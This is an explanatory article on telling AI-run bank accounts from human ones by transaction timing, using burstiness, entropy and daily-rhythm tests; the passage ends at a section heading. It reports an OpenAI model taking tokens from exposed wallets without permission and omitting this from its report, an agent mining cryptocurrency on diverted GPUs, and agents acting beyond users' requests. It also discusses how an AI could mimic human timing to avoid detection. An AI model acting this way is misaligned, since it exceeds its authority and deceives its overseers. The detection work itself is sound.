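# Telling AI-Controlled Accounts from Human Customers by Their Transactions

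## What transaction records show and whom the test is looking for

Banks keep a record of every payment their customers make, and have long searched those records for signs of fraud and money laundering. A newer question is whether the records can also show that an AI system, rather than a person, is running an account. This became a practical question in 2026, as AI agents reached ordinary bank customers. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out whole tasks for its user, such as booking a trip or moving savings. On 22 October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that large US banks were finding outside agents operating in customer accounts without the banks' permission. Some of the agents appeared to attempt things their users had not asked for. The story's unnamed sources said that many banks could not tell whether an agent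 was following the customer's instructions. One bank executive had trouble distinguishing agents that customers had let in from agents that had got in by themselves.

Most of these agents logged in with a username and password that their users had given them, which most banks' rules forbid. Mills described many of the cases this way in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks in the story, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. The Axios story contains no count of affected accounts and no case of an agent taking a customer's money.

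Several banks had already restricted outside AI agents by then. On 13 October Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors that the bank would keep them out of customer accounts. A spokesperson told Hong (2026), in *'You don't want rogue agents'*, that the bank turns away agents it detects using a customer's credentials. Citigroup does not let third-party agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America is limiting them until it works out who is liable for payments an AI authorised, and it wants a human to approve money leaving an account, according to Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) counts four institutions that acted in one week, including the broker Charles Schwab, though all four still let approved services read balances. Global News' *AI agents banned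 by several of Canada's biggest banks as fears grow* reports that some of Canada's largest banks also banned agents.

The numbers known so far are small. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, spoke of a given agent trying to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*). Two weeks earlier, he had said that it was "not many". The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest, and Albu cites an estimate that paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year. An agent that moves idle cash to a better account threatens this income, so the bans are weak evidence of how dangerous the agents are.

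The bans that the banks have described work mainly at login. An agent that a bank fails to recognise there can make payments like any other user, and the bank then has to judge it partly by those payments.

### Ledger data and session data

Two kinds of data are relevant to whether an AI or a person controls an account. Ledger data includes each payment's time, amount, payer, payee and channel (such as card, transfer or cash machine), along with the balance. Session data is what a website or app records while someone uses it, such as typing, scrolling, clicks and device details. When a customer pays an electricity bill on a phone, the payment adds one line to the ledger but may add several hundred entries to the session log, including a wrong turn in the menu and a pause before pressing the last button.

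The ledger does not show how the decision to pay came about, payments that someone began and abandoned, or how often anyone checked a balance. Hong describes how Meta's agent Muse reads its users' accounts through Plaid, a company that passes financial data between banks and apps. An agent that only reads accounts does not appear in the ledger. Each bank also sees only its own transactions, so it usually loses track of money sent to an account elsewhere.

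Session data has different gaps. A company that uploads a payroll file produces no typing or scrolling worth studying, and neither does an agent that connects to the bank through a programming interface instead of the website. The log ends at logout, so it doesn't show what happened to the money afterward. The firm that runs the website or app keeps the log, and outside researchers rarely see it, whereas anyone can read the ledger of a public blockchain, the shared record behind cryptocurrencies. Most of the markers discussed here therefore come from ledger data. A marker is a measurable feature of an account's transactions that is more common under one kind of control than another.

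Even the recorded time of a payment can mislead. Many records carry the posting date, when the bank entered the payment in the account, which may differ from when somebody initiated it. A card purchase at two o'clock on Saturday morning may post on Monday with the rest of the weekend's transactions. An analyst who takes the posting time for the real one misses the night-time activity and attributes to the customer a machine-like regularity that comes from the bank's overnight processing. Any test of timing needs the moment of initiation, preferably to the second, and any test that depends on the hour of day also needs the customer's time zone.

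### Four populations

The accounts in such a record fall into four populations. In the most familiar one, a person pays by hand, as when a tenant opens a banking app and sends the rent. Wurster's impression is that few of Schwab's clients want to turn their finances over to an outside agent, so most retail customers probably behave this way for now.

Other customers have an agent that acts with their permission. According to Cohen, the broker Robinhood announced in May 2026 that investors could connect outside agents to their accounts, and these agents can trade shares and make card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. The German bank Scalable Capital requires customers to approve every trade that an AI assistant proposes, and the assistant cannot make payments or withdraw money. Customers have much more control under Scalable Capital's arrangement, but the ledger may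 well look the same under both.

Long-established business software makes up another population. A payroll system that pays four hundred employees on the last Friday of the month needs no AI. It follows rules that the company set. The company is an accountable principal, meaning an identifiable person, or an organisation run by such people, who authorised the activity and answers for it. The customer who connects an agent to a Robinhood account is one too. Software that moves money with an accountable principal's authority is legitimate automation, whether it is a payroll program or a shopping agent.

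That leaves accounts that an AI runs with no accountable principal. Nobody has confirmed a set of such accounts, and the nearest documented case is not a close match. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get it running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Running the code required a fee, and the model had neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. According to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the model first tried to get free test tokens. When that failed, it wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses whose recovery phrases (the lists of words that unlock a wallet) were public, found one with enough funds, and paid the fee from it. It left the spending out of its final report.

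The tokens had little real-world value, and the model had a principal for its task, which OpenAI had set, but not for the spending. OpenAI found the case three months later by auditing the model's earlier runs, whereas in the ledger the fees would have looked like valid payments from a wallet, made with the correct key.

Most detection methods try to determine whether an account is automated. That test separates people who pay by hand from authorised agents, payroll systems and AIs that answer to nobody. The safety question concerns only those AIs. Even a perfect detector of automation would flag every payroll account in the bank.

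The populations also overlap. If an agent has its user's password and permission to pay bills, and then makes transactions the user never asked for, only some of the account's activity has a principal behind it. Criminals may use agents too. Hong cites a Cloud Security Alliance note on a campaign in which three AI agents allegedly worked together to breach at least 27 organisations and took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. If a criminal set such agents to work, a human is in control but hides to avoid being held accountable. A search for accounts without an accountable principal would find both accounts run this way and accounts run by a rogue AI, meaning an AI system acting outside the control of anyone responsible for it. Banks have reason to look for both, but investigators need evidence from outside the ledger to tell which they have found. Schemes that make agents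 prove who authorised them address part of that problem.

### Why an AI might want money

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. Money would help it pursue almost any goal, since money buys computing time, data, online services and human labour. An AI that had escaped its developer would also need someone to pay for its servers. The Sepolia model sought tokens only once it needed them to pay a fee and finish its task. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes an agent called ROME that, without any instruction, took graphics processors meant for its own training and used them to mine cryptocurrency. Neither system is reported to have opened a bank account or built up savings over months. The two cases support the claim that AI systems sometimes try to get resources nobody gave them, but they don't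 show what a long-lived account would look like.

The list of suspected markers therefore comes from reasoning about how software works. A program can run continuously, so its account might be active at all hours. A scheduler starts jobs at set intervals, which would make transactions regular. One system can operate a hundred accounts almost as easily as one, and loses less when a bank closes one of them, so it might run many in parallel, perhaps coordinating deposits too small to attract attention individually. Since an AI has no rent or groceries to pay for, it might also reinvest incoming money immediately, which would distinguish it from a household. These markers are plausible but conjectural, and some experts doubt the timing markers in particular.

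### Three tests for a marker

Each marker has to pass three tests. The obvious one is separation: whether the marker takes clearly different values for machines and for people.

The next criterion is survival, or whether the marker is still informative when payroll software, trading systems and shopping agents are ordinary customers. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, the consultant Zor Gorelov imagines a customer who tells an AI assistant to check her current account every day and move anything above $2,000 into savings. Her account would show two of the suspected markers, regular timing and rapid reinvestment, even though she is accountable for it. Gorelov warns that transfers like these can confuse systems for detecting fraud and money laundering, because their builders had human habits in mind. Many customers may soon want such an arrangement. Albu notes that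 the average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while the accounts to which an assistant could move the cash pay 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, the difference is at least $320 a year.

The last test is how much an AI would have to give up to look human. Delaying a payment until nine in the morning takes a line of code and a few hours of waiting. Leaving money idle for weeks, as people do, means forgoing the return on it, and no program can produce five years of salary and rent payments overnight. A marker that an AI can easily avoid showing will catch only careless systems. That may still be useful, but the marker's absence is only weak evidence that a human controls the account.

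### AUC and false positives

Studies usually report how well a score separates two groups as the AUC ("area under the curve"). The AUC is the chance that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a detector gives three software-run accounts the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four human-run accounts the scores 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are twelve ways to pair a software-run account with a human-run one. The account at 0.9 scores higher than all four human-run accounts, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than three. The software-run account ranks higher in ten of the twelve pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

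To act on the scores, a bank has to pick a threshold. If it flags every account that scores above 0.6, it catches two of the three software accounts but also flags the person who scored 0.8. That person's account is a false positive, meaning that the detector flags it although it isn't in the group the bank is looking for. One of the four human accounts is flagged, so the false positive rate is 25%.

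The AUC doesn't reflect how rare the target is, but rarity determines whether the alarms are useful. Suppose a bank has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to AIs with no accountable principal, and a detector catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It flags 90 target accounts and 9,999 others, so about one alarm in 112 is real. Suppose also that 100,000 of the million accounts are legitimate automation, and that the detector responds to automation in general and flags 90% of these too. False positives then rise to about 99,000, and only about one alarm in 1,100 is real.

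An AUC also depends on which two groups are compared. A score could have an AUC of 0.95 for separating software from people but only 0.5 for separating a rogue AI from a payroll system. The second comparison is the one that matters for safety, and nobody can measure it directly without a confirmed set of rogue accounts. Researchers have to use stand-ins, such as automated traders or accounts that a bank has closed for fraud, and the results apply to a rogue AI only to the extent that it behaves like the stand-in.

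## Measuring the gaps between transactions

An account's inter-event time is the gap between one transaction and the next. An analyst can compute it from timestamps alone, so it is among the easiest markers to test. People tend to pay in bursts with long gaps between them, whereas a scheduler repeats the same gap or a few different ones.

### Why human activity comes in bursts

Models of human activity long assumed Poisson timing, in which an action is equally likely at every moment. Long gaps are then very rare. An account that averages one payment a day would go ten days without one only about once in 22,000 gaps. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, studied the emails of several thousand people and found that a user would send several messages in quick succession and then none for a long time. Very long gaps were far more common than Poisson timing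 predicts, so statisticians would call the distribution of gaps heavy-tailed. Barabási cited similar results for printing jobs, online games and trades in currency futures.

Barabási's model attributes very long waits to the way people prioritize tasks. A person keeps a short list of tasks with random priorities, always does the one with the highest priority, and then replaces it with a new task. High-priority tasks get done almost at once, while a low-priority task waits as long as newer ones outrank it. The probability of waiting a time τ falls roughly as 1/τ, so very long waits can occur even with a list of two tasks. These waits disappear if the person instead picks tasks at random or in order of arrival, rules that Barabási associated with service counters and computers.

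Critics objected within the year, and Barabási, Goh and Vazquez answered them in *Reply to Comment on "The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics"*. In 2008 Malmgren and colleagues proposed instead that people act at random moments, but at a rate that rises and falls with the day and the week. Karsai and Jo's 2024 review, *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena*, still lists several kinds of explanation, including task priorities, memory of one's own recent activity, and outside factors. *Static heterogeneity generates apparent universality in first-passage bursty dynamics* (2026) attributes an apparently universal pattern to fixed differences.

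The cause of the bursts affects how useful they are for detection. If they come from choosing tasks by priority, an AI agent that ranks its tasks could produce them too. The only distinctly human part of Barabási's model is the short task list, which represents our limited memory. Karsai and Jo describe a version with a list of any length that still produces heavy tails when tasks arrive about as fast as the agent completes them. If bursts come mainly from inactivity at night and on weekends, a burstiness score largely repeats what a test for daily rhythm measures, and a bank should not count the two as separate evidence.

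### Mean, spread and burstiness

Suppose an account makes nine payments, with gaps of 1, 1, 2, 1, 45, 1, 3 and 90 hours. The gaps add up to 144 hours, so their mean, m, is 18. To get the standard deviation, s, the analyst subtracts 18 from each gap, squares the results, averages the squares (943.75) and takes the square root, which is 30.7. The burstiness formula in Karsai and Jo's review combines the two numbers:

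B = (s − m) / (s + m)

B is −1 when all gaps are equal and 0 for Poisson timing, and it approaches 1 when the spread is much larger than the mean. This account has a B of 12.7/48.7, or about 0.26. A second account, with gaps of 24, 24, 24, 24, 23, 25, 24 and 24 hours, has a mean of 24 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so its B is about −0.96.

| | Irregular account | Daily account |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap (hours) | 18 | 24 |
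| Standard deviation (hours) | 30.7 | 0.5 |
| Coefficient of variation (s/m) | 1.71 | 0.02 |
| Burstiness B | 0.26 | −0.96 |
| B corrected for a short record | 0.53 | −0.97 |
| Entropy with one-hour bins (bits) | 2.00 | 1.06 |

The daily account might belong to an AI that moves spare cash every morning, but a standing order, which is an instruction to a bank to pay a fixed sum on fixed dates, produces a similar score. Rent paid on the first of each month, for example, has gaps of 28 to 31 days and a B of about −0.94. A low burstiness score can show that somebody set up a schedule, but not whether a tenant, a payroll department or a rogue AI did so.

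The table's corrected B deals with a flaw in the formula. In a record of n events, the standard deviation cannot exceed roughly m√(n − 1), so with nine payments B has a ceiling of about 0.48 however bursty the customer is. Karsai and Jo give a version that can reach 1 for any n:

Bₙ = (√(n + 1)·s − √(n − 1)·m) / ((√(n + 1) − 2)·s + √(n − 1)·m)

The correction hardly matters for long records. Karsai and Jo report a B of 0.914 for one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia, who made about 1.1 million edits.

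### Entropy and the position on the clock

Burstiness uses only the mean and the spread, so it can miss a program that alternates between several fixed gaps. Entropy measures how evenly the gaps are distributed over different lengths. The analyst sorts the gaps into bins, finds the share p of gaps in each bin, and computes

H = −Σ p log₂ p

In the irregular account, half of the gaps last one hour and each of the four other lengths makes up one eighth, which gives 2 bits. The daily account scores 1.06 bits. Eight gaps of eight different lengths would score the maximum, 3 bits.

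These scores depend heavily on the choice of bins. If the analyst rounds gaps to whole days, the daily account's score drops to 0 and the irregular one's to 1.06, which is what the daily account scored with one-hour bins. If the analyst measures to the second, a daily job that starts a few seconds early or late each time may get the full 3 bits. Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018) faced the same trade-off in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets* and chose fifteen bins after a few tests.

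Plain entropy also ignores the order of the gaps. A program that pays at eight in the morning and six in the evening alternates between gaps of 10 and 14 hours. The entropy of these gaps is 1 bit, even though each gap can be predicted from the one before. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) therefore uses conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the next gap that remains once the preceding gaps are known. In a short record, most long sequences of gaps occur only once, so they look perfectly predictable. To correct for this, the paper adds a penalty equal to the plain entropy multiplied by the share of sequences that occur only once. Chu and colleagues computed the corrected value for several sequence lengths and kept the lowest.

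A chi-square test looks at the clock instead of the gaps. Researchers introduced it for Twitter in 2011, and Lundberg and colleagues give the details. Human actions should fall about equally often on every minute of the hour and every second of the minute, while scheduled jobs tend to start on the hour or at another set minute. The test compares the observed count O in each bin with the expected count E:

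χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

With 60 payments and fifteen four-minute bins, the expected count is 4 per bin. If payments were equally likely to fall in any bin, the score would exceed 24 only about one time in twenty. A customer whose bins hold between 1 and 7 payments might score about 10. A program that always pays on the hour puts all 60 in the first bin and scores 840. Lundberg and colleagues leave out the hour of day because people also sleep and work at set times.

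Each test can miss automated accounts that the other catches. If a daily program adds a random delay of up to an hour, its payments spread evenly over the minutes and it passes the chi-square test, but its B is still about −0.97. An agent that runs every half hour, with a one-in-ten chance of finding something to pay each time, has gaps so varied that its B is about −0.03, almost the value for Poisson timing. The chi-square test would still catch this agent if it pays soon after it starts running.

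### Tests on Twitter and Ethereum

Most of the evidence on these statistics comes from Twitter, where posts have exact timestamps and researchers could collect them in bulk. It applies only partly to payments, because a bot can post a thousand times for free, while every payment requires money and usually a payee.

Ghosh, Surachawala and Lerman (2011), in *Entropy-based Classification of 'Retweeting' Activity on Twitter*, studied how users passed on 687 popular links. For one advertisement, about 28% of the gaps between posts lasted exactly 604 seconds, a narrow peak typical of a scheduler. For another, almost two thirds of the gaps were zero seconds. Automation can therefore produce extreme bursts as well as extreme regularity, and a detector that looks only for low B would miss the bursts.

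Chu and colleagues tested entropy on 6,000 accounts that they had sorted by hand into equal groups of humans, bots and "cyborgs", meaning accounts that a person and a program share. Entropy alone put 82.8% of accounts in the right group, compared with 33% for guessing. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since heavily automated posting was one of the signs the researchers had used to identify bots. The full system, which also used the posts' text, links and sending device, reached 96.0%. It misclassified 1.4% of humans and 2.3% of bots, but 8.4% of cyborgs. Cyborg-like accounts may become common in banking, since a customer who buys groceries by hand and lets an agent pay the bills would have one.

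A 2013 study, quoted in Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act*, also found that long gaps in activity follow a different pattern in personal accounts than in automated ones. Personal accounts differed in the same way from "managed" accounts, which a team runs for a company or celebrity. Measuring the gaps between payments could therefore lead a bank to mistake a company's account for an automated one, since several employees may share it.

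Timing did much worse during major news. *Broker Bots* (Mittal, 2014) compared 377 bots with 115 other accounts during five events, including the Boston Marathon bombing. The gaps had a similar mean and spread in both groups, presumably because everyone was reacting to the same news. A classifier was right 85.10% of the time without timing features and 66.54% of the time with them. With enough data, a classifier should learn to ignore useless features, so a fall this large suggests that this one was fitting noise in a small sample. Paydays, holiday sales and market crashes could affect payments similarly, by making people and programs act at the same time.

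Fontanelli, Venegas and Mansilla (2021), in *Analyzing time series activity of Twitter political spambots*, avoided the circularity in the earlier labels. Three people judged 9,752 accounts from the 2020 US election dispute by their profiles alone and marked 970 as suspected bots. Timing features alone had an AUC of about 0.6 and caught 13% to 22% of the suspects, depending on the method. Profile and other non-timing features had an AUC of 0.74, and adding timing raised it only to 0.76. Fontanelli and colleagues conclude that political bots had learned to imitate human timing, but shorter records and mistaken labels could also have lowered the score, and the study's results cannot separate these effects. Accounts needed only five posts in a period of intense activity to qualify, while Chu and colleagues computed entropy only for accounts with more than 100.

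Ethereum is closer to banking, since its ledger records transfers of value. *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network* (Zwang, Somin and colleagues, 2018) measured the minutes between each wallet's consecutive transactions and pooled the results for the whole network. The distribution was heavy-tailed, with spikes at multiples of 24 hours. Many of the transactions in those spikes came from mining pools, groups that share computing power and distribute the earnings to their members. Another spike, at 1,032 minutes, appeared on a single day in May 2018 and came from wallets collecting free tokens in a giveaway.

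Zwang and colleagues assumed that the spikes were bots and had no labelled accounts to measure errors against. The heavy tail is also weaker evidence of human behaviour than it looks, because pooling wallets that act every minute with wallets that act every month produces a heavy-tailed distribution even when each wallet has Poisson timing. The mining pools show that the marker works poorly where ordinary automation is common, since a pool that pays its members on a daily schedule is doing what a payroll department does.

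Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer (2024), in *Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, used labelled addresses. Two annotators sorted 270 addresses by hand into 137 bots and 133 humans, and a third broke the tie in 31 cases. The best-known of the three classifiers they tried, a random forest, used 83 features and was right 83% of the time. When it called an address a bot, it was right 87% of the time, and it found 77% of the bots. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the humans. If only one address in a hundred were a bot, about one in sixteen flagged addresses would be a bot.

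The five most influential features in that study were the spread of activity over the hours of the day, two measures of how often an address transacts, the highest fee it paid, and the length of its daily pause. The regularity of gaps was not among them. Niedermayer and colleagues took their addresses from two consecutive blocks of the blockchain, which made very active addresses more likely to be included. The annotators saw graphs and summary statistics of each address before labelling it, so some of the agreement between timing and labels may come from their own ideas about how bots behave. None of these studies used bank accounts.

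### Agents that follow tasks instead of a timetable

Older bots mostly ran on timers or reacted to simple triggers. An agent built on a language model may also run on a timer, but each time it runs, it decides whether there is anything to do. The largest body of evidence on how this affects the gaps comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on software called OpenClaw, which wakes them at regular intervals.

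Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, computed the coefficient of variation, s/m, for 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Li classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 (a B below −0.33) as autonomous. The 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 (a B above 0) were classified as human-influenced, on the theory that a person's prompts make an agent's timing less regular. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found irregular gaps, with a coefficient above 0.7, in 99 of the 100 most active agents. The median gaps were under four minutes, although the scheduler wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default.

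Either people were steering nearly all of the busiest agents, or irregular timing is normal for agents of this kind. Li supports the first explanation with evidence from a 44-hour shutdown of the site. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after it ended. But every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand, so the early returns show which owners were paying attention, and those owners did not necessarily prompt the posts. Li also found no significant link between an account's timing and promotional or similar markers in its posts. The second explanation can account for irregular timing without human steering, since an agent that wakes on schedule and acts only sometimes already has a B near zero, as in the half-hourly example above.

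Timing also varies between agents. In the browser sessions recorded for *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), ChatGPT's agent had the most variable gaps between its requests to websites, while Gemini's sent requests at even intervals. These differences may not be visible in transaction records, because the timing of an agent's payments often depends on someone else. If an agent pays invoices as they arrive or buys whatever its owner asks for, the gaps between its payments reflect the habits of the suppliers or the owner.

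### Batches, coarse clocks and short records

In bank records, B can depend heavily on whether the analyst counts simultaneous payments separately or as one event. Suppose a payroll system pays four hundred employees at the same moment on the last Friday of every month. If each payment counts separately, 399 of every four hundred gaps are zero and one lasts about a month. B is then about 0.90, nearly the same as for the Wikipedia editor, and the account looks extremely human. If each batch counts as a single event, the gaps are 28 or 35 days, B falls to about −0.80, and the same account looks clearly scheduled. Banks also create such batches when they post transactions overnight.

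The chi-square test is the first to fail when timestamps are coarse. If a record holds only the date, software often fills in midnight, so every customer appears to pay exactly on the hour. Ethereum has a milder version of this problem. Each transaction carries the time of its block, and after a network change in September 2022, blocks came at multiples of twelve seconds. The recorded second could then take only five values, so the test would flag any address with enough transactions, whoever controlled it.

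Many accounts have too few payments for B to be reliable. After the first four gaps of the irregular account above (1, 1, 2 and 1 hours), B would have been −0.49, which looks like a machine, because the gaps of 45 and 90 hours that make the customer look human came later. A household that makes 25 payments a month needs about four months to pass the threshold of 100 events that Chu and colleagues used, and a new account set up to receive stolen money may be empty by then.

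Timing is also easy to imitate. A program can produce Poisson timing by drawing each waiting time at random from an exponential distribution. Chu and colleagues expected that bots could copy human timing only by posting much less. For payments, too, imitation can mean waiting, and the loss from waiting depends on how urgent the payments are. A program that moves savings once a day on average would have to wait more than three days about one time in twenty. On $10,000 at 4% interest, a three-day delay costs about $3. A trading bot that profits from price differences lasting a few seconds would lose its whole business, but a bank would expect such a customer to be automated.

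## Testing for a daily rhythm

People usually sleep at about the same hours each day, while a program can make payments at any hour. An analyst can look for a part of the day when an account is regularly inactive, or measure how strongly its payments concentrate around one time of day. Researchers have used similar gaps in phone records for years. *Social Physics* (2018) describes a study of 900,000 phone users in 36 cities that treated inactivity as a sign of rest, and another that found that individuals' calling patterns persist over time.

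### The longest silent window

To find the silent window, the analyst places all of an account's payments on a single 24-hour clock, regardless of date, and looks for the longest stretch without any. For 40 payments made at random times, this window averages almost nine hours if a person pays only between 7:00 and 23:00, and about 2.6 hours if the payments fall across the whole day. However, a single taxi fare at 3:00 can spoil the test by cutting the person's window roughly in half.

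Niedermayer and colleagues used a version that allows for an occasional late night. They divided each Ethereum address's record into two-day intervals, found the longest gap between transactions in each, and averaged the results. Two days always contain one complete night, whatever the time zone. Their classifier treated a short average gap as evidence of a bot. This measure only works for busy accounts. An account with 40 payments a month makes about three every two days. If three payments fall at random moments within two days, the longer of the two gaps between them averages 18 hours, far more than a night's sleep, so the measure can't be used to tell people from programs at that rate.

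A third version comes from web security. Hoetzlein (2025), in *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip*, takes the time between a visitor's first and last request of the day, subtracts the longest gap, and by default flags visitors with more than six hours left. That limit would be too strict for payments. A person who pays at 8:00, 13:00, 18:00 and 22:00 has a range of 14 hours and a longest gap of five, which leaves nine, so they would be flagged. Bots' active hours also varied in the logs that Hoetzlein examined, which came from a small water-testing organisation. Many crawlers ran around the clock, but one ran for about three hours a day at shifting times, and a group of others ran for eight to twelve hours a day.

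### Hour-of-day amplitude

The amplitude uses every payment instead of only the edges of the longest gap. Each payment time t, in hours, becomes an arrow of length 1 on a 24-hour clock face, at the angle θ = 2πt/24. The analyst averages the arrows and doubles the length of the result:

A = (2/n) · √((Σ cos θ)² + (Σ sin θ)²)

The arrows are necessary because an ordinary average treats times just before and just after midnight as far apart. *Feature engineering strategies for credit card fraud detection* (Correa Bahnsen, Aouada and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a customer who pays at 2:00, 3:00, 22:00 and 23:00. The ordinary average is 12:30, far from all four payments. The average arrow points to half past midnight, and its length of 0.86 gives an amplitude of 1.72.

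Doubling the length gives the amplitude, which is the height of the account's daily wave above its average rate, divided by that rate. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this definition in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* to payments over x402, a protocol through which software buys online services. The amplitude ranges from 0, when activity has no daily wave, to 2, when all payments come at the same time of day. At an amplitude of 1, a smooth wave falls to zero at the quietest hour and reaches twice the average at the busiest.

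For activity spread evenly over w hours of the day, the amplitude is 2·sin(πw/24)/(πw/24). For 16 waking hours, the amplitude is 2 × 0.866/2.094, or about 0.83. For an eight-hour office day, it is 1.65.

A high amplitude therefore doesn't prove that an account belongs to a person. The daily account in the previous section, whose gaps were nearly all 24 hours, has an amplitude of 1.99, while the irregular account has 1.74. A program that pays at 8:00 and 20:00 has an amplitude of 0, because its arrows point in opposite directions and cancel. The daily account and this program both keep strict schedules, so both have a low burstiness score B, which helps identify them as programs.

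### How many payments the test needs

A few dozen random arrows rarely cancel exactly. Adding n of them is like taking n steps of equal length in random directions, which on average ends about √(πn)/2 steps from the start. Dividing that distance by n and doubling it gives a noise floor of roughly √(π/n). For 40 payments the floor is 0.28, so an account with no rhythm still appears to have a weak one. The table shows what to expect from activity spread randomly across all hours.

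| Payments | Average amplitude | Amplitude exceeded one time in 20 | Average longest silent window (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 5.1 |
| 40 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.2 |

US consumers make 47 payments a month on average, 16 of them by credit card and 15 by debit card, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026). A credit card company that sees 16 payments cannot conclude much from one month, because random activity scores above 0.87 one time in 20 and the evenly active sleeper scores only about 0.83. After three months and 48 payments, random activity scores above 0.50 one time in 20, and the sleeper rarely scores that low. Many cards take much longer to reach 48 payments. The Spanish bank BBVA recorded about 15 million operations a month on 7 million cards in 2011 and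 2012, or roughly two per card, and at that rate 48 payments take almost two years.

Short records also distort comparisons between accounts, because noise alone raises the score of an account with few payments. Subtracting 4/n from the squared amplitude, where n is the number of payments, removes most of this effect. Dividing the day into narrow slots does not help when payments are few. In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) built time-of-day profiles for 3,321 Ethereum addresses, some with as few as five sent transactions. Slots of four to six hours worked best for matching pairs of addresses with the same owner.

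### One account at a time

Measuring a customer's transaction times in a different time zone turns all the arrows by the same angle, so the length of their average, the amplitude, stays the same. Unlike most tests based on the hour of day, the amplitude can therefore be used without knowing the customer's time zone, as long as the customer stays in one.

Pooling customers removes this advantage. If one customer lives in London and another in Los Angeles, eight hours behind, and each has an amplitude of 0.83, their combined payments have an amplitude of only 0.41. If customers are spread evenly across time zones, the combined amplitude is zero, even if they all sleep eight hours a night. Ling and colleagues measured each payer separately because the pooled payments of a service with users in many countries can show as little daily rhythm as a machine's.

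Pooling a group's activity can help show where its members live if they live near each other. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026) infers an online community's time zone from its hourly activity counts alone. A bank could similarly check whether a busy account's quiet hours match the night at the customer's address. However, a program can shift the timing of its payments with a change to its settings. The Reddit paper describes timing signals as difficult to counterfeit, which is plausible for a community of thousands because all its members would have to shift their hours.

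### Daily and weekly rhythms in real records

Card payments follow a strong daily pattern. *The topology of card transaction money flows* (Zanin, Papo and colleagues, 2016) reports little activity at night in the BBVA records, with peaks at Spanish lunchtime, from 13:00 to 14:00, and dinnertime, from 20:00 to 22:00. Activity fell on Sundays but not on Saturdays. The gaps between payments on the same card also tended to cluster around multiples of 24 hours, most clearly for cards with few payments. Zanin and colleagues attribute this to personal habits, such as visiting the petrol station at the same hour each morning.

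Shop hours could produce much of the same pattern. If a customer can use a card only while shops are open, the payments fall in the same part of each day, and gaps between payments near a multiple of 24 hours become more common even if the customer has no habits. *Influence of sociodemographic characteristics on human mobility* (2014), which also uses BBVA data, attributes low Sunday spending to the closure of most Spanish businesses that day. But shop hours cannot explain all the variation between customers. The study found that one group, about a third of the individuals, spent relatively more in the mornings and on weekdays, while another spent more after 18:00 and at weekends.

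Online purchases follow a daily rhythm even though online shops never close. In *Portrait of an Online Shopper* (2015), most purchases were made during working hours, and there were 32.6% more purchases on Mondays than on Sundays. The weekly difference is clear in a large dataset but nearly useless for judging a single account. An account with 47 payments a month would have about two more on Mondays than on Sundays over the whole month, and chance often produces a larger difference.

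These studies show that customers as a whole have a daily rhythm, but they did not compare people with machines. Niedermayer and colleagues made that comparison on Ethereum, and in their classifier, activity spread over many hours of the day counted as evidence of a bot. Ling and colleagues found weaker rhythms in wallets that circulate an operator's own money than in those that pay advertised services.

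Twitter provides contrary evidence. *BotShape* (Wu, Ye and Mou, 2023) compared thousands of bots with 1,083 genuine users and found that the share of accounts active in each hour was similar in the two groups, but the number of tweets was not. Bots posted most at 17:00 and least at 6:00, while people posted most at 5:00 and least at around 11:00, so the bots kept more ordinary hours by the clock the study used. Wu and colleagues call the divergence evident, but it does not show that bots lack a daily rhythm.

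The most likely reason for the odd human peak is that the times weren't local. Twitter records posts in universal time, and 5:00 UTC is 21:00 or 22:00 in California. If so, the difference between the groups may reflect where the users and the bots' operators lived. BotShape's average accuracy of 98.52% doesn't show how much the daily rhythm helped, because the system also used the shapes of accounts' weekly and monthly activity. The paper doesn't report amplitudes for individual accounts, so readers can't tell how well amplitude would have separated bots from humans.

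### People who look like machines

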